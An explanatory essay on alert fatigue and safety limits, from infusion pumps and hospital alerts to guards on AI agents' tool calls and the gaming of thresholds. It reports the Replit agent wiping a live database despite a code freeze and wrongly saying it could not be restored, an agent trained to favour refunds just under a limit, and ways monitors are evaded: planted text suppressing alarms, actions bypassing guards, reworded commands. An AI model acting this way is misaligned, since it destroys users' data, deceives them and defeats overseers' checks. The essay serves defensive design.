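Nurses used the library for 96 percent of these infusions, far more than in the Boston trial. That may be partly because all the institutions had joined a programme that analysed their pump data. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (2026) puts library use at roughly 65 to 80 percent in the first year after installation.

Souza and colleagues also count "good catches", meaning alerts that led to reprogramming, and attribute 68 percent of them to hard limits. This overstates what the data show about hard limits, because the count includes every hard-limit alert, even if the nurse then abandoned the infusion or left the library. Warnings that nurses could override led to a change in only about one infusion in 100. Nobody knows how many of those changes prevented harm, because the data don't show whether the original dose was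 dangerous.

### When an override is right

A nurse who overrides a pump's alert may have information that the pump lacks. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need a large increase in a drug immediately. Finding out how often overrides are mistakes requires reviewing patients' records, which researchers have done for the alerts that doctors see when they order drugs by computer.

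*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. Reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, and the share depended heavily on the type of alert. It was 63 to 100 percent for allergy alerts, 44 to 89 percent for dose alerts and 0 to 95 percent for drug interaction alerts. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

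One of the studies looked at maximum-dose alerts in intensive care. Doctors overrode 93 percent of them, according to Poly and colleagues. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* reports that almost 90 percent of those overrides were appropriate and that insulin was the drug most often involved. So out of 100 alerts, doctors correctly overrode about 83, wrongly overrode about 10 and accepted 7. Even if all 7 accepted alerts were justified, doctors dismissed about 10 of the 17 alerts they should have heeded.

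A high override rate can mean both that most of the alerts are useless and that people are overriding the useful ones. Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries after inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase.

### Thirty-nine pills

In 2013 a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one. Robert Wachter, a physician there, wrote a book about the case and discussed it in an interview with UCSF (2015). The boy, called Pablo Garcia in the book, had come in for a routine colonoscopy related to a rare genetic disease, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016).

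The doctor meant to order 160 milligrams, or one tablet, but like Citigroup's trader entered the right number in the wrong unit. For children under 40 kilograms, the order form defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to EyeWorld. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight of about 38.5 kilograms and produced an order for 38½ tablets.

The software flagged the overdose, but each time a person kept the dose, essentially because everyone trusted the electronic record, according to MDedge. Colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports. The order then went to a packaging robot, which packed the overdose as ordered. The hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot because the machine was so accurate, according to Rough Type, a blog that quotes Wachter's account at length. The nurse later told Wachter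 she had thought "what a good kid he is" for taking all the pills. Hours later the patient had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016).

The volume of alerts helps explain why people clicked past this one. Wachter has estimated that doctors at the hospital might see 30,000 alerts a month and pharmacists 160,000, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*. At 10 seconds each, the pharmacists' alerts would take about 440 hours a month, or nearly three full-time jobs. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings without scrolling through them, much as these hospital staff had learned to click past alerts.

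The hospital had considered hard limits on doses but decided against them. Slackfeed (2015), another blog, quotes Wachter's explanation that many patients had rare diseases or were in research studies, so doses several times the published maximum would usually be fine. Hundreds of hard stops would also have led to angry phone calls from doctors demanding that pharmacists override them.

That is a good argument against tight limits but not against an absurdity bound. Even if some patient really needed five of these tablets at once, a hard stop at ten would have blocked 39. In *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices suggests a similar "catastrophic dose limit" for hospitals that don't reliably record patients' weights. The limit would stop a massive overdose until someone had reconsidered it, though it wouldn't ensure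 that a dose is right.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Hospitals have no widely accepted limit on the number of alerts per person, but industry does. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together the targets from the main standards for control rooms in process plants:

- On average, about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console. Two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor.
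- No more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. Above that rate the operator faces an alarm flood, which should happen less than 1 percent of the time.
- About 80 percent of alarms at low priority, 15 percent at medium and 5 percent at high.

The first target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. If alarms arrive faster than that, some go unanswered.

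Real plants have often far exceeded these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peak rates were 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. The recommended average works out to 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, but investigators once counted 8,500 in one such shift at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

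By this standard, intensive care is also overloaded. PSNet cites a study in which bedside monitors produced 187 warnings per patient per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The industrial targets are for a seated operator with one set of screens, so they are probably too lenient for a nurse, who also has to wash, feed and medicate patients.

### Fewer alerts, ranked alerts and hard stops

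The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that rarely matter. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched at randomly assigned times to a system that warned only about drug combinations that are dangerous in intensive care. After the switch, staff gave 12 percent fewer high-risk combinations. The gain is modest, but the trial measured what patients received, not just how many alerts staff accepted. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before, so part of the gain may come from adding useful alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones.

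Software companies have hesitated to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning, according to PSNet. Adding a useless alert carries less legal risk for the company but gives clinicians one more to read. In a control room, engineers can often start by fixing the few alarms that repeat most, as the IChemE Safety Centre recommends. The Centre also suggests replaying the past month or year of alarms to see what a proposed change would have done.

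Ranking alerts by severity lets a system record the minor ones without interrupting anyone. In the example of a million actions, suppose the 15 trips beyond the absurdity bound interrupt a person, and the sensitive guard's other 9,994 trips go into a log. The interruptions stay credible, and someone can search the log for patterns later. But the log contains four harmful actions that have already gone ahead, so this approach works best for actions the company can reverse.

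Labeling a warning "critical" doesn't ensure that people will heed it. PSNet reports that clinicians override most warnings, including those about potentially severe harm. It contrasts this with aircraft cockpits, whose designers keep minor alerts to a minimum. The industrial target of 5 percent for high-priority alarms has the same purpose, because a high-priority label on half of all alarms wouldn't help an operator decide which to handle first.

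Another remedy is to turn soft limits into hard ones. In a 2010 randomized trial, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing a common antibiotic together with warfarin, a blood thinner. Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of the alerts, compared with 14 percent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the stop had also held up correct orders, delaying treatment that four patients needed.

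Making every soft limit on an infusion pump hard would be a mistake. In the data from Souza and colleagues, nurses overrode about 1.2 million soft-limit alerts. If only half of those overrides were right, hard limits would have blocked nearly 600,000 correct infusions, and many nurses would have switched to basic mode, where even absurd doses get through. A TechTarget article on a review of hard stops mentions one study in which clinicians accepted them well, probably because they were rare. Approval prompts in AI agents carry the same risk, because a user who sees too many may turn them off.

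Hospitals can choose where to set a hard limit by testing it before use. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a neonatal unit that programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. The researchers ran 226 test cases, which included correct rates, rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and mix-ups between drugs. Testing both correct and incorrect rates shows where a limit would cause false alarms and which errors it would miss.

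If a hard stop is set at a multiple of the usual dose, the multiple has to depend on the drug. ISMP recommends a hard stop for conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug, at 1.5 milligrams per kilogram. Doctors give the lipid-based forms in larger doses, so a normal lipid-based dose can be a dangerous overdose of the conventional form, and a stop at ten times the usual dose would let it through. ISMP has also warned many times about patients receiving methotrexate daily when they should take it weekly. Each dose is the right size, so only a limit on frequency would catch the error.

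## Guards on the actions of AI agents

A guard on an AI agent sits between the language model that proposes an action and the tool that carries it out, much as an infusion pump's dose limits sit between the nurse and the motor.

A language model only produces text, so it can't move money or delete a file by itself. The program around the model, called the harness, checks that text for a tool call, which is a structured request such as pay("Harbour Print", 4800). The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next step. A guard can run in the harness just before the call, as Claude Code's hooks do. It can also run in the tool, in a gateway (a separate program that relays calls to tools), or in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file and network connection.

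### A guard for a payment tool

A rule for such a guard usually consists of an event that triggers the check, a condition to test, and a reaction that follows if the condition is met. AgentSpec, which *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes as a language for runtime safety rules, builds each rule from these parts.

Suppose the shop from earlier sections also has an agent that pays its suppliers. In plain pseudocode, the guard could look like this:

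```
when the agent calls pay(payee, amount):

    if amount is missing, not a number, or not above 0:
        block
    if amount > 20,000:
        block
    if paid_today + amount > 30,000:
        block
    if payee has fewer than 5 past payments:
        hold for a person
    if amount > 10 × median(past payments to payee):
        hold for a person
    otherwise:
        add amount to paid_today, then pay
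```

The shop has already paid $25,000 today when the agent makes three more requests, all to suppliers it has paid many times.

| Request | Fixed cap ($20,000) | Daily total ($30,000) | Ten times the usual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 to the landlord, usually $6,000 | Exceeds it | Not reached | Not reached | Blocked |
| $4,800 for packaging, usually $48 | Passes | Passes, at $29,800 | 100 times the usual | Held for a person |
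| $6,000 to the landlord | Passes | Exceeds it, at $31,000 | Not reached | Blocked |

The agent confused cents with dollars in the first two requests. The cap catches this error in the rent but not in the packaging bill, because $4,800 is an ordinary sum for the shop as a whole. Only a comparison with past payments to that supplier reveals the error in the packaging bill.

The third request is the corrected rent, and the guard blocks it because of the shop's other payments that day. This is a false alarm, unless the agent already paid the rent that morning. The guard can't distinguish the two cases because it adds up amounts without checking what they are for.

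If a clerk approves a held payment an hour later, the guard has to check the daily total again, because other payments may have gone out in the meantime. The guard should take past payments from the shop's own records, not from anything the agent writes. Even then, a fake invoice for $60 from a known supplier passes every check.

### What such a guard can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. For example, "No more than $30,000 leaves in a day" is a safety property, but "Every supplier eventually gets paid" isn't, because however long a supplier has waited, the payment could still come. With a 30-day deadline, a violation would happen at a definite moment, but the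 guard still couldn't prevent it, because blocking actions doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied edit automata, monitors that can also hold actions back and insert new ones. Under the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, an edit automaton can withhold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. Ray proves that a guard on tool calls can't do the same, because it has to decide on the payment before the confirmation exists. The guard can't take back a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a sequence that would have complied.

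Ray also shows that a guard that gets correct answers to the questions in its rules can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the guard's memory is enough to tell allowed histories from forbidden ones. For a daily cap per recipient, the guard needs one counter for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent can't change.

Developers may also want software that checks the rules themselves, for instance to find a rule that can never fire. No program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that rise and fall and can be tested for zero. The check is always possible if the counters only rise and each rule compares one of them with a fixed number. Caps, quotas and revoked permissions meet these conditions, so totals that reset each day are easier to analyse than several balances that rise and fall.

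The guard can't always get correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information. For such questions, Ray shows that the available information limits how few misses are possible at a given rate of false alarms, and that combining or wrapping judges that all use the same information can't overcome this limit.

### Actions that never reach the guard

The theory also assumes that every action passes through the guard. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tests that assumption by listing 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and working out which of them a guard in each position can check. A gateway in front of web-based tools is certain to check only one. The harness's own permission system checks five, and a guard in the kernel could check 13. Five of the paths, including a background process that keeps running after the call that started it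 has ended, escape every guard outside the kernel.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 fixed actions, without a language model, through real guards and compared the guards' logs with the records of a separate sensor in the kernel. A gateway combined with the harness's permission system checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections and accessed credentials. ActPlane, a guard in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together, the guards would have checked every action except one network message, of a type that ActPlane doesn't cover.

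The kernel has access to far less detail, though. It can detect that a process has connected to a bank but not how much money the process is sending, so it can't apply the payment guard's limits. The tests also covered only four of the 15 paths, and an action counts as checked even if the guard makes the wrong decision about it.

An agent that can run its own code and read the bank's access key can pay someone without calling the payment tool, which is another reason to keep the key in a separate service.

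### Gates that raised task success

Guards usually reduce the amount of work an agent completes, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where they increased it. The study used 50 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an airline's agent to change or cancel bookings. The airline's policy exists only in the agent's instructions. The tools accept any well-formed request, so if the agent cancels a ticket against the policy, the cancellation goes through without an error. When the agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78 percent of its failures left the database wrong without any error message.

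Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools that change bookings. Each gate was a short piece of code that read the airline's database and gave the agent a reason when it blocked a call. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs, and from 30.8 to 43.1 percent in a repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs. The estimated chance of solving a task five times in a row rose from 8 to 26 percent.

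In one task, the customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The gate reads the database, so the false time doesn't affect it.

The researchers also compared each blocked call with a correct solution of the task.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
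|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the rules? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change leave the number of passengers alone? | 9 | 9 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. Removing it lowered success, while removing any other gate raised success slightly. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that one accurate gate may work as well as a mixed set. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, which shows that a rule in ordinary code can be consistent and still be wrong.

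With the same gates, the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, although nobody has repeated that test. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already enforce their own rules, the success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, largely because a faulty gate rejected requests that the agent had corrected. A company that controls its tools can build the rules into them and skip the gates. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the airline gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

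### When the data has changed

A gate can read the right database and still act on old information. If it checks a supplier's approval at 10:00 and the payment goes out at 10:05, someone may have withdrawn the approval in between.

The usual protection is a version check. Every record has a number that rises with each change, and the write goes through only if the number is the same as when the agent read the record. This blocks a payment even if the only change was a correction to the supplier's phone number. A condition check instead tests the facts the action depends on, such as the payment's approval, when the agent writes.

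Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these guards on 16 database operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access. Just before the write, they introduced a change. In 1,600 trials per guard the change made the action unsafe, and in another 1,600 it was harmless. Without a guard, all the unsafe actions went through. The version check and the condition check both stopped all of them, but the version check also blocked 80 percent of the actions after harmless changes, while the condition check blocked none of these.

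The 80 percent comes from how Zheng and colleagues built the test. Four fifths of the harmless changes altered the record itself, and a version check blocks every such change. In a real company the figure could be much higher or lower, depending on how often people edit records for unrelated reasons.

The condition check covers only conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that its rules didn't mention, such as an approval that had expired or a new program that needed the file the agent was about to delete, and the check missed all five. The version check stopped three of them because those changes also altered the record. Neither check slowed the database measurably.

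The guard's safety also depends on where it gets the version number. When it used the number in the agent's request, 4.9 percent of all decisions led to unsafe writes, because the models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record. When the software stored the number itself, there were no unsafe writes.

What an agent does after a block depends heavily on the message it gets. When Zheng and colleagues told small models that the record had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy, the models retried the same unsafe action after 48 percent of blocks. This fell to 1.6 percent when the message included the failed condition and its current value. A message such as "This supplier's approval was withdrawn at 10:03" is therefore much better than "version conflict".

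### The 29.3 percent figure

Zheng and colleagues also mention that formal monitors fire on 29.3 percent of harmless runs. The figure comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), and it is weaker evidence about formal monitors than it seems.

A formal monitor checks a record of events against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for stating which events must come before others. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. They applied the rules to recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. The monitor flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful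 attacks and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent).

In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works without anyone approving its actions, so a rule against unapproved payments fires on every payment. The false-alarm rate is therefore the share of harmless tasks that involve a risky kind of action. It was 79.2 percent in the banking tasks, where people ask the agent to pay bills. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword list would have given the same results.

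Whatever its cause, the false-alarm rate is far too high to justify blocking actions automatically. If one run in a thousand were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 420 would be correct.

Rules that use more of the record work better. Kekatos and colleagues tried one that fires on a payment only if the recipient hasn't appeared in the account's earlier transactions. It raised 6 false alarms in 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 for the general payment rule, but it caught 70.0 percent of successful attacks, down from 79.2 percent. The harmless sample is tiny, but the narrower rule also avoided 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs with many different models.

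An attacker can get around this rule by planting a single line that lists the attacker's account as a known recipient. That line suppressed 94 percent of the alarms. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made, and the planted line no longer worked. The change didn't increase false alarms or misses, so a test without an attacker would have shown no difference between the two versions.

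Recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark, have more realistic approvals. In 52.5 percent of its 1,980 runs, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything. The five general rules would probably raise fewer false alarms on these recordings, but the recordings contain no attacks, so we can't use them to test which attacks the rules would catch.

### Looking ahead in driving and shopping

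Simplex, as described earlier, switches to a simpler controller before it is too late to recover. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied the same idea to language-model agents. They first define a margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a situation is then

V = max over policies (min over time ℓ)

V is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model called ReGuard to estimate V for each possible action. When the estimate for the agent's proposed action is zero or less, the guard substitutes the action it rates safest.

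In a driving simulation, the model reads a text description of obstacles and steers a car that moves at a constant 10 metres a second. When ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2 percent for a guard that knew the exact positions. However, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, recognising only 56 percent of the actions from which its recovery would fail.

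Pandya and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whether the next move would cause a crash, and stopped the simulation whenever it predicted one. This gave the fewest crashes, but the car reached the goal no more often than without a guard. Stopping the simulation also halts the car instantly, which a real car can't do. Adding a recovery controller helped little, because the classifier's warnings came too late.

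The ReGuard shopping test is a rare test of a numeric limit. The agent has to get a cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded agent using Llama 3.1 8B removed some of the cheaper items first and checked out at $118.98. ReGuard removed a better set of five and checked out at $40.94.

ReGuard met the budget in seven of eight carts, compared with four or five for the unguarded Llama models and seven for GPT-4o without special training. A difference of two or three carts in eight is weak evidence. A single line of code that blocks any checkout above $50 would have prevented overspending in all eight, though some customers would have been left without an order. Looking ahead therefore helps to complete the purchase but isn't needed to prevent overspending.

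### Approval prompts and auto mode

Many guards for agents end by asking a person to approve an action. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by isolating the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or by switching off all permission checks.

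Auto mode is a third option, in which a separate model called a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

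Hyrax reports a more informative, direct test in which Anthropic gave testers 1,053 dangerous commands to review. The testers blocked 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, but approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline within a session.

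Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. A plan describes a whole task, so users see fewer of them, and a rejection often means only that they want something different. The rejection rate still suggests that people read a few large requests more closely than many small ones.

BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives earlier error rates from Anthropic. Of 10,000 real requests from inside the company, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the over-eager actions could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

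Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate from an outside test, 81 percent on 128 requests to change software systems. Many of the risky changes were made through file edits that bypassed the classifier. The requests were also deliberately ambiguous, which made them harder than ordinary work. The 81 percent and the 0.4 percent measure different errors on different requests, and neither predicts how often auto mode will fail for a particular company.

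### Fixed rules and model-based guards

These guards faced different tests, so the table can't rank them, but it does show how widely results vary within each kind.

| Guard | Kind | Misses | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition check, Zheng and colleagues | Fixed | None of 1,600 unsafe changes, but all five undeclared hazards | None of 1,600 harmless changes | None measurable |
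| Five general rules, Kekatos and colleagues | Fixed | 30% of successful attacks | 29% of harmless runs | Tested on recordings |
| Small model as judge, Ray | Model | Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs | Blocked 78% of all calls | An extra model decision per action |
| Auto mode, BestHub | Model | 5.7% of staged leaks, 17% of over-eager actions | 0.4% of requests | Small, according to Anthropic |

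A fixed rule works well when the question is narrow and the guard has the data to answer it, as with Zheng's condition check and Reddy's cancellation gate. A model can handle questions that nobody has reduced to a rule, but its errors are harder to predict. The judge in Ray's experiment stopped most attacks mainly because it blocked most calls, and the agent's success on its tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A gate with a larger judge blocked only 12 percent of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, which might not be a real improvement on 45.

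Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, so testing a guard on recordings of past runs can give misleading results. In a paired test of 389 tasks, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the guard and five that succeeded only with it.

Fixed rules for commands tend to miss forbidden commands that are written in a different way. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tested a gate made by their own company, Pheo, on an agent following 53 sets of published instructions. The agent attempted a forbidden action with 23 of the sets, and the gate stopped all 23. But when Taneja and Weber rewrote forbidden commands in eight equivalent ways, the gate recognised only 52 percent on average. It recognised none of the versions that downloaded a program in one command and ran it in another, because each command looked harmless on its own.

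It is reasonable to combine fixed rules with a model's judgment. AgentTrust (Yang, 2026) uses 170 fixed rules and can refer ambiguous actions to a model. It also looks for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and uploading it. If the model is unreachable, AgentTrust holds the action for review. The fixed rules alone gave the intended verdict in 95 percent of 300 test cases. They reached 96.7 percent on another 630, but Yang had adjusted the rules by then, so that figure is probably optimistic for new cases.

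Fixed rules rarely add enough delay to be a reason to avoid them. Taneja and Weber's gate added about 68 milliseconds per call, nearly all of it spent starting a program, and He and Yu's control layer for cloud systems added 12.4 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice either delay, because an agent often takes several seconds to write its next step. Having a model check an action takes longer and costs money each time, which is one reason to let fixed rules settle the clear cases first.

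Very little of this evidence concerns numeric limits. The only test of a dollar limit used eight shopping carts. Ray proved that a guard can enforce a daily cap but did not test a cap experimentally. The recordings that Kekatos and colleagues used have no timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rate cap or a daily total. None of these studies tested an absurdity bound or a ten-times alarm.

These results provide even less evidence about real harm. The bookings, attacks and budgets were artificial, and Anthropic used its 10,000 real requests to test for false alarms. The case for numeric limits on agents rests mostly on losses that occurred when no limit was in force, such as the accounting agent's $50,000 bill.

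### Replit's deleted database

Some serious harm involves no unusual numbers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent then wiped the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he got the database back.

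A limit on money, request size or number of calls would not have stopped this. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, like the one Summer Yue gave before an agent deleted her emails.

The most reliable protection would have been to limit the agent's permissions. If the agent's password works only on a test copy of the database, its commands cannot damage the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases.

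The freeze could also have been a setting that the agent can't change. A guard would read that setting before every write, much as Reddy's cancellation gate reads the booking, and block the write while the freeze is on. This doesn't require judging whether a particular command is dangerous.

A guard that holds destructive commands for approval is harder to build, because it has to recognise which commands are destructive. A list of words such as "delete" isn't enough, since a routine command that updates a database's structure can also discard tables. Running the command on a copy first is safer because it shows what would be lost. A numeric limit is then useful if it applies to the command's effect. A cap of 10,000 deleted records would not have stopped the deletion of a database with about 2,400 records, but a cap of 20 percent of any table would have.

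The approval prompt would also need to describe that effect. Lemkin might well have approved "update the database?" after dozens of similar prompts, but "This removes every record in the live database" would have been much harder to approve by habit. An automatic backup before each such command would help even if the user clicked yes, provided the agent could not delete the backup.

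## How limits are gamed

A $1,000 refund limit changes which refunds people request. A clerk may split a genuine $1,500 refund in two so that the customer doesn't have to wait. A thief may keep every false claim below $1,000. An agent trained to settle claims without human help may learn to favour amounts below the limit. Each of these can leave a cluster of refunds below the limit, so the shop has to find the cause before it can choose a remedy.

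### Citigroup's split order

In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to take over its holdings of three stocks from a competitor bank. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at that day's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. One holding, of 3,516,027 shares, was worth more than the exchange's €20 million limit on a single order, so the exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale.

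The staff who handled rejections noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares, as the limit required, but only the larger one reached the closing auction in time. They found the rejected sale after the auction. Citigroup had bought about 85 percent of a normal day's trading volume, with no cap on the price, and sold nothing. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

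Splitting the order was legitimate. The loss came from doing it in a hurry and completing just part of a trade that made sense only as a whole, much like Aave's half-applied update. According to the PRA, the trader hadn't told these staff that the two orders belonged together, and their monitoring software neither linked related orders nor ranked alerts by size.

Citigroup later changed its trading software to keep orders within each exchange's limit. This prevents a repeat of the accident, but the exchange's limit will now rarely stop a mistaken order, because the software splits large orders into pieces small enough to pass. The firm therefore has to apply its own limit to the whole order before the software splits it.

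### Deposits below a reporting threshold

A 1970 US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) reports that by the mid-1980s criminals were breaking large sums into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring or smurfing, and that Congress outlawed it in 1986. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, describes a typical case in *Structuring and Tax Charges*. The operator of a charity made over 100 cash transactions of less than $10,000 each, totaling more than $1 million. Investigators noticed the pattern in reports from several banks, and the operator went to prison.

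Economists call a cluster of values next to a threshold "bunching". *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) looked for it in trades on 22 cryptocurrency exchanges in the summer of 2020. New international standards required exchanges to verify a customer's identity for trades of 1,000 dollars or euros and above. Some countries required this check for every customer, and others had not yet adopted any rule.

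Nershi counted the trades in steps of 10 dollars and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the 100 dollars just below the threshold. The curve shows how many trades to expect in that range if nobody is avoiding the check. Where only larger trades required a check, five of the six groups of trades had significantly more than expected. Nershi describes the excess as two to eight times the expected number, but Nershi's formula divides the excess across all ten steps in the range by the expected count for one step, so the excess is about 20 to 80 percent. Exchanges that checked everyone or no one had no excess.

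After the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold during the study, the share of Bitcoin trades in the 10 dollars just below it rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges. The share is of trades within a 500-dollar range, where an average 10-dollar step would hold 2 percent. Nothing similar happened at 500 or 1,500 dollars, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the rise. Nershi had only about nine days of data from before the change and doesn't treat this result as definitive.

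Bunching doesn't show which trades are criminal, since an honest customer may dislike handing over identity documents. People also have other ways to hide money. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) reports that US banks began to see more structuring in spring 2020, when many cash businesses had to close. Criminals had probably been mixing their money with these businesses' takings and now had to deposit it separately. If so, the number of deposits below the threshold had understated how much illegal cash was reaching the banks.

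### What rules on linked transactions add

The US rule against structuring covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if their purpose is to evade cash reports. Lowering the reporting threshold to $5,000 would only lead criminals to make smaller deposits. Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* quotes the rule's full definition. If a customer deposits $9,900 on each of several days, the bank doesn't have to add up the deposits for the ordinary cash report. But it should report them as suspicious if the customer seems to be avoiding that report, according to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*.

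A rule based on purpose is harder to avoid but also harder to follow. A tax regulation quoted in WTOP's *If you deposit a lot of cash does your bank report it* (2021) states that structuring is illegal even if the money is legal. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 in cash every week may look like a launderer until someone asks about its business.

Software can't reliably judge a customer's purpose, but it can add up refunds to the same customer, order or bank account. A cap of 1,000 dollars in total refunds per customer per month would block the second of the clerk's two 750-dollar refunds, and it would block a thief's small claims once they exceeded that total. The clerk needs a quick way to get the full 1,500 dollars approved, or staff may bypass the cap as factory workers bypass machine guards.

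The shop also has to decide which refunds count as linked. If it links them only by customer account, a thief with several accounts can get past the cap, but linking them by address will hold up legitimate refunds in a student residence.

### Training that favours results just inside the limit

Citigroup's engineers deliberately wrote software that keeps orders within exchange limits. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the shop trains its refund agent by giving it one point for each claim it settles alone and none for a claim that the guard holds. If the shop owes a customer 1,050 dollars, the agent gets no point for requesting that amount, but it gets one for requesting 1,000 dollars, which the guard allows. After enough training, the agent may pay 1,000 dollars to everyone who is owed slightly more, so those customers lose money even though the agent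 never breaks the limit.

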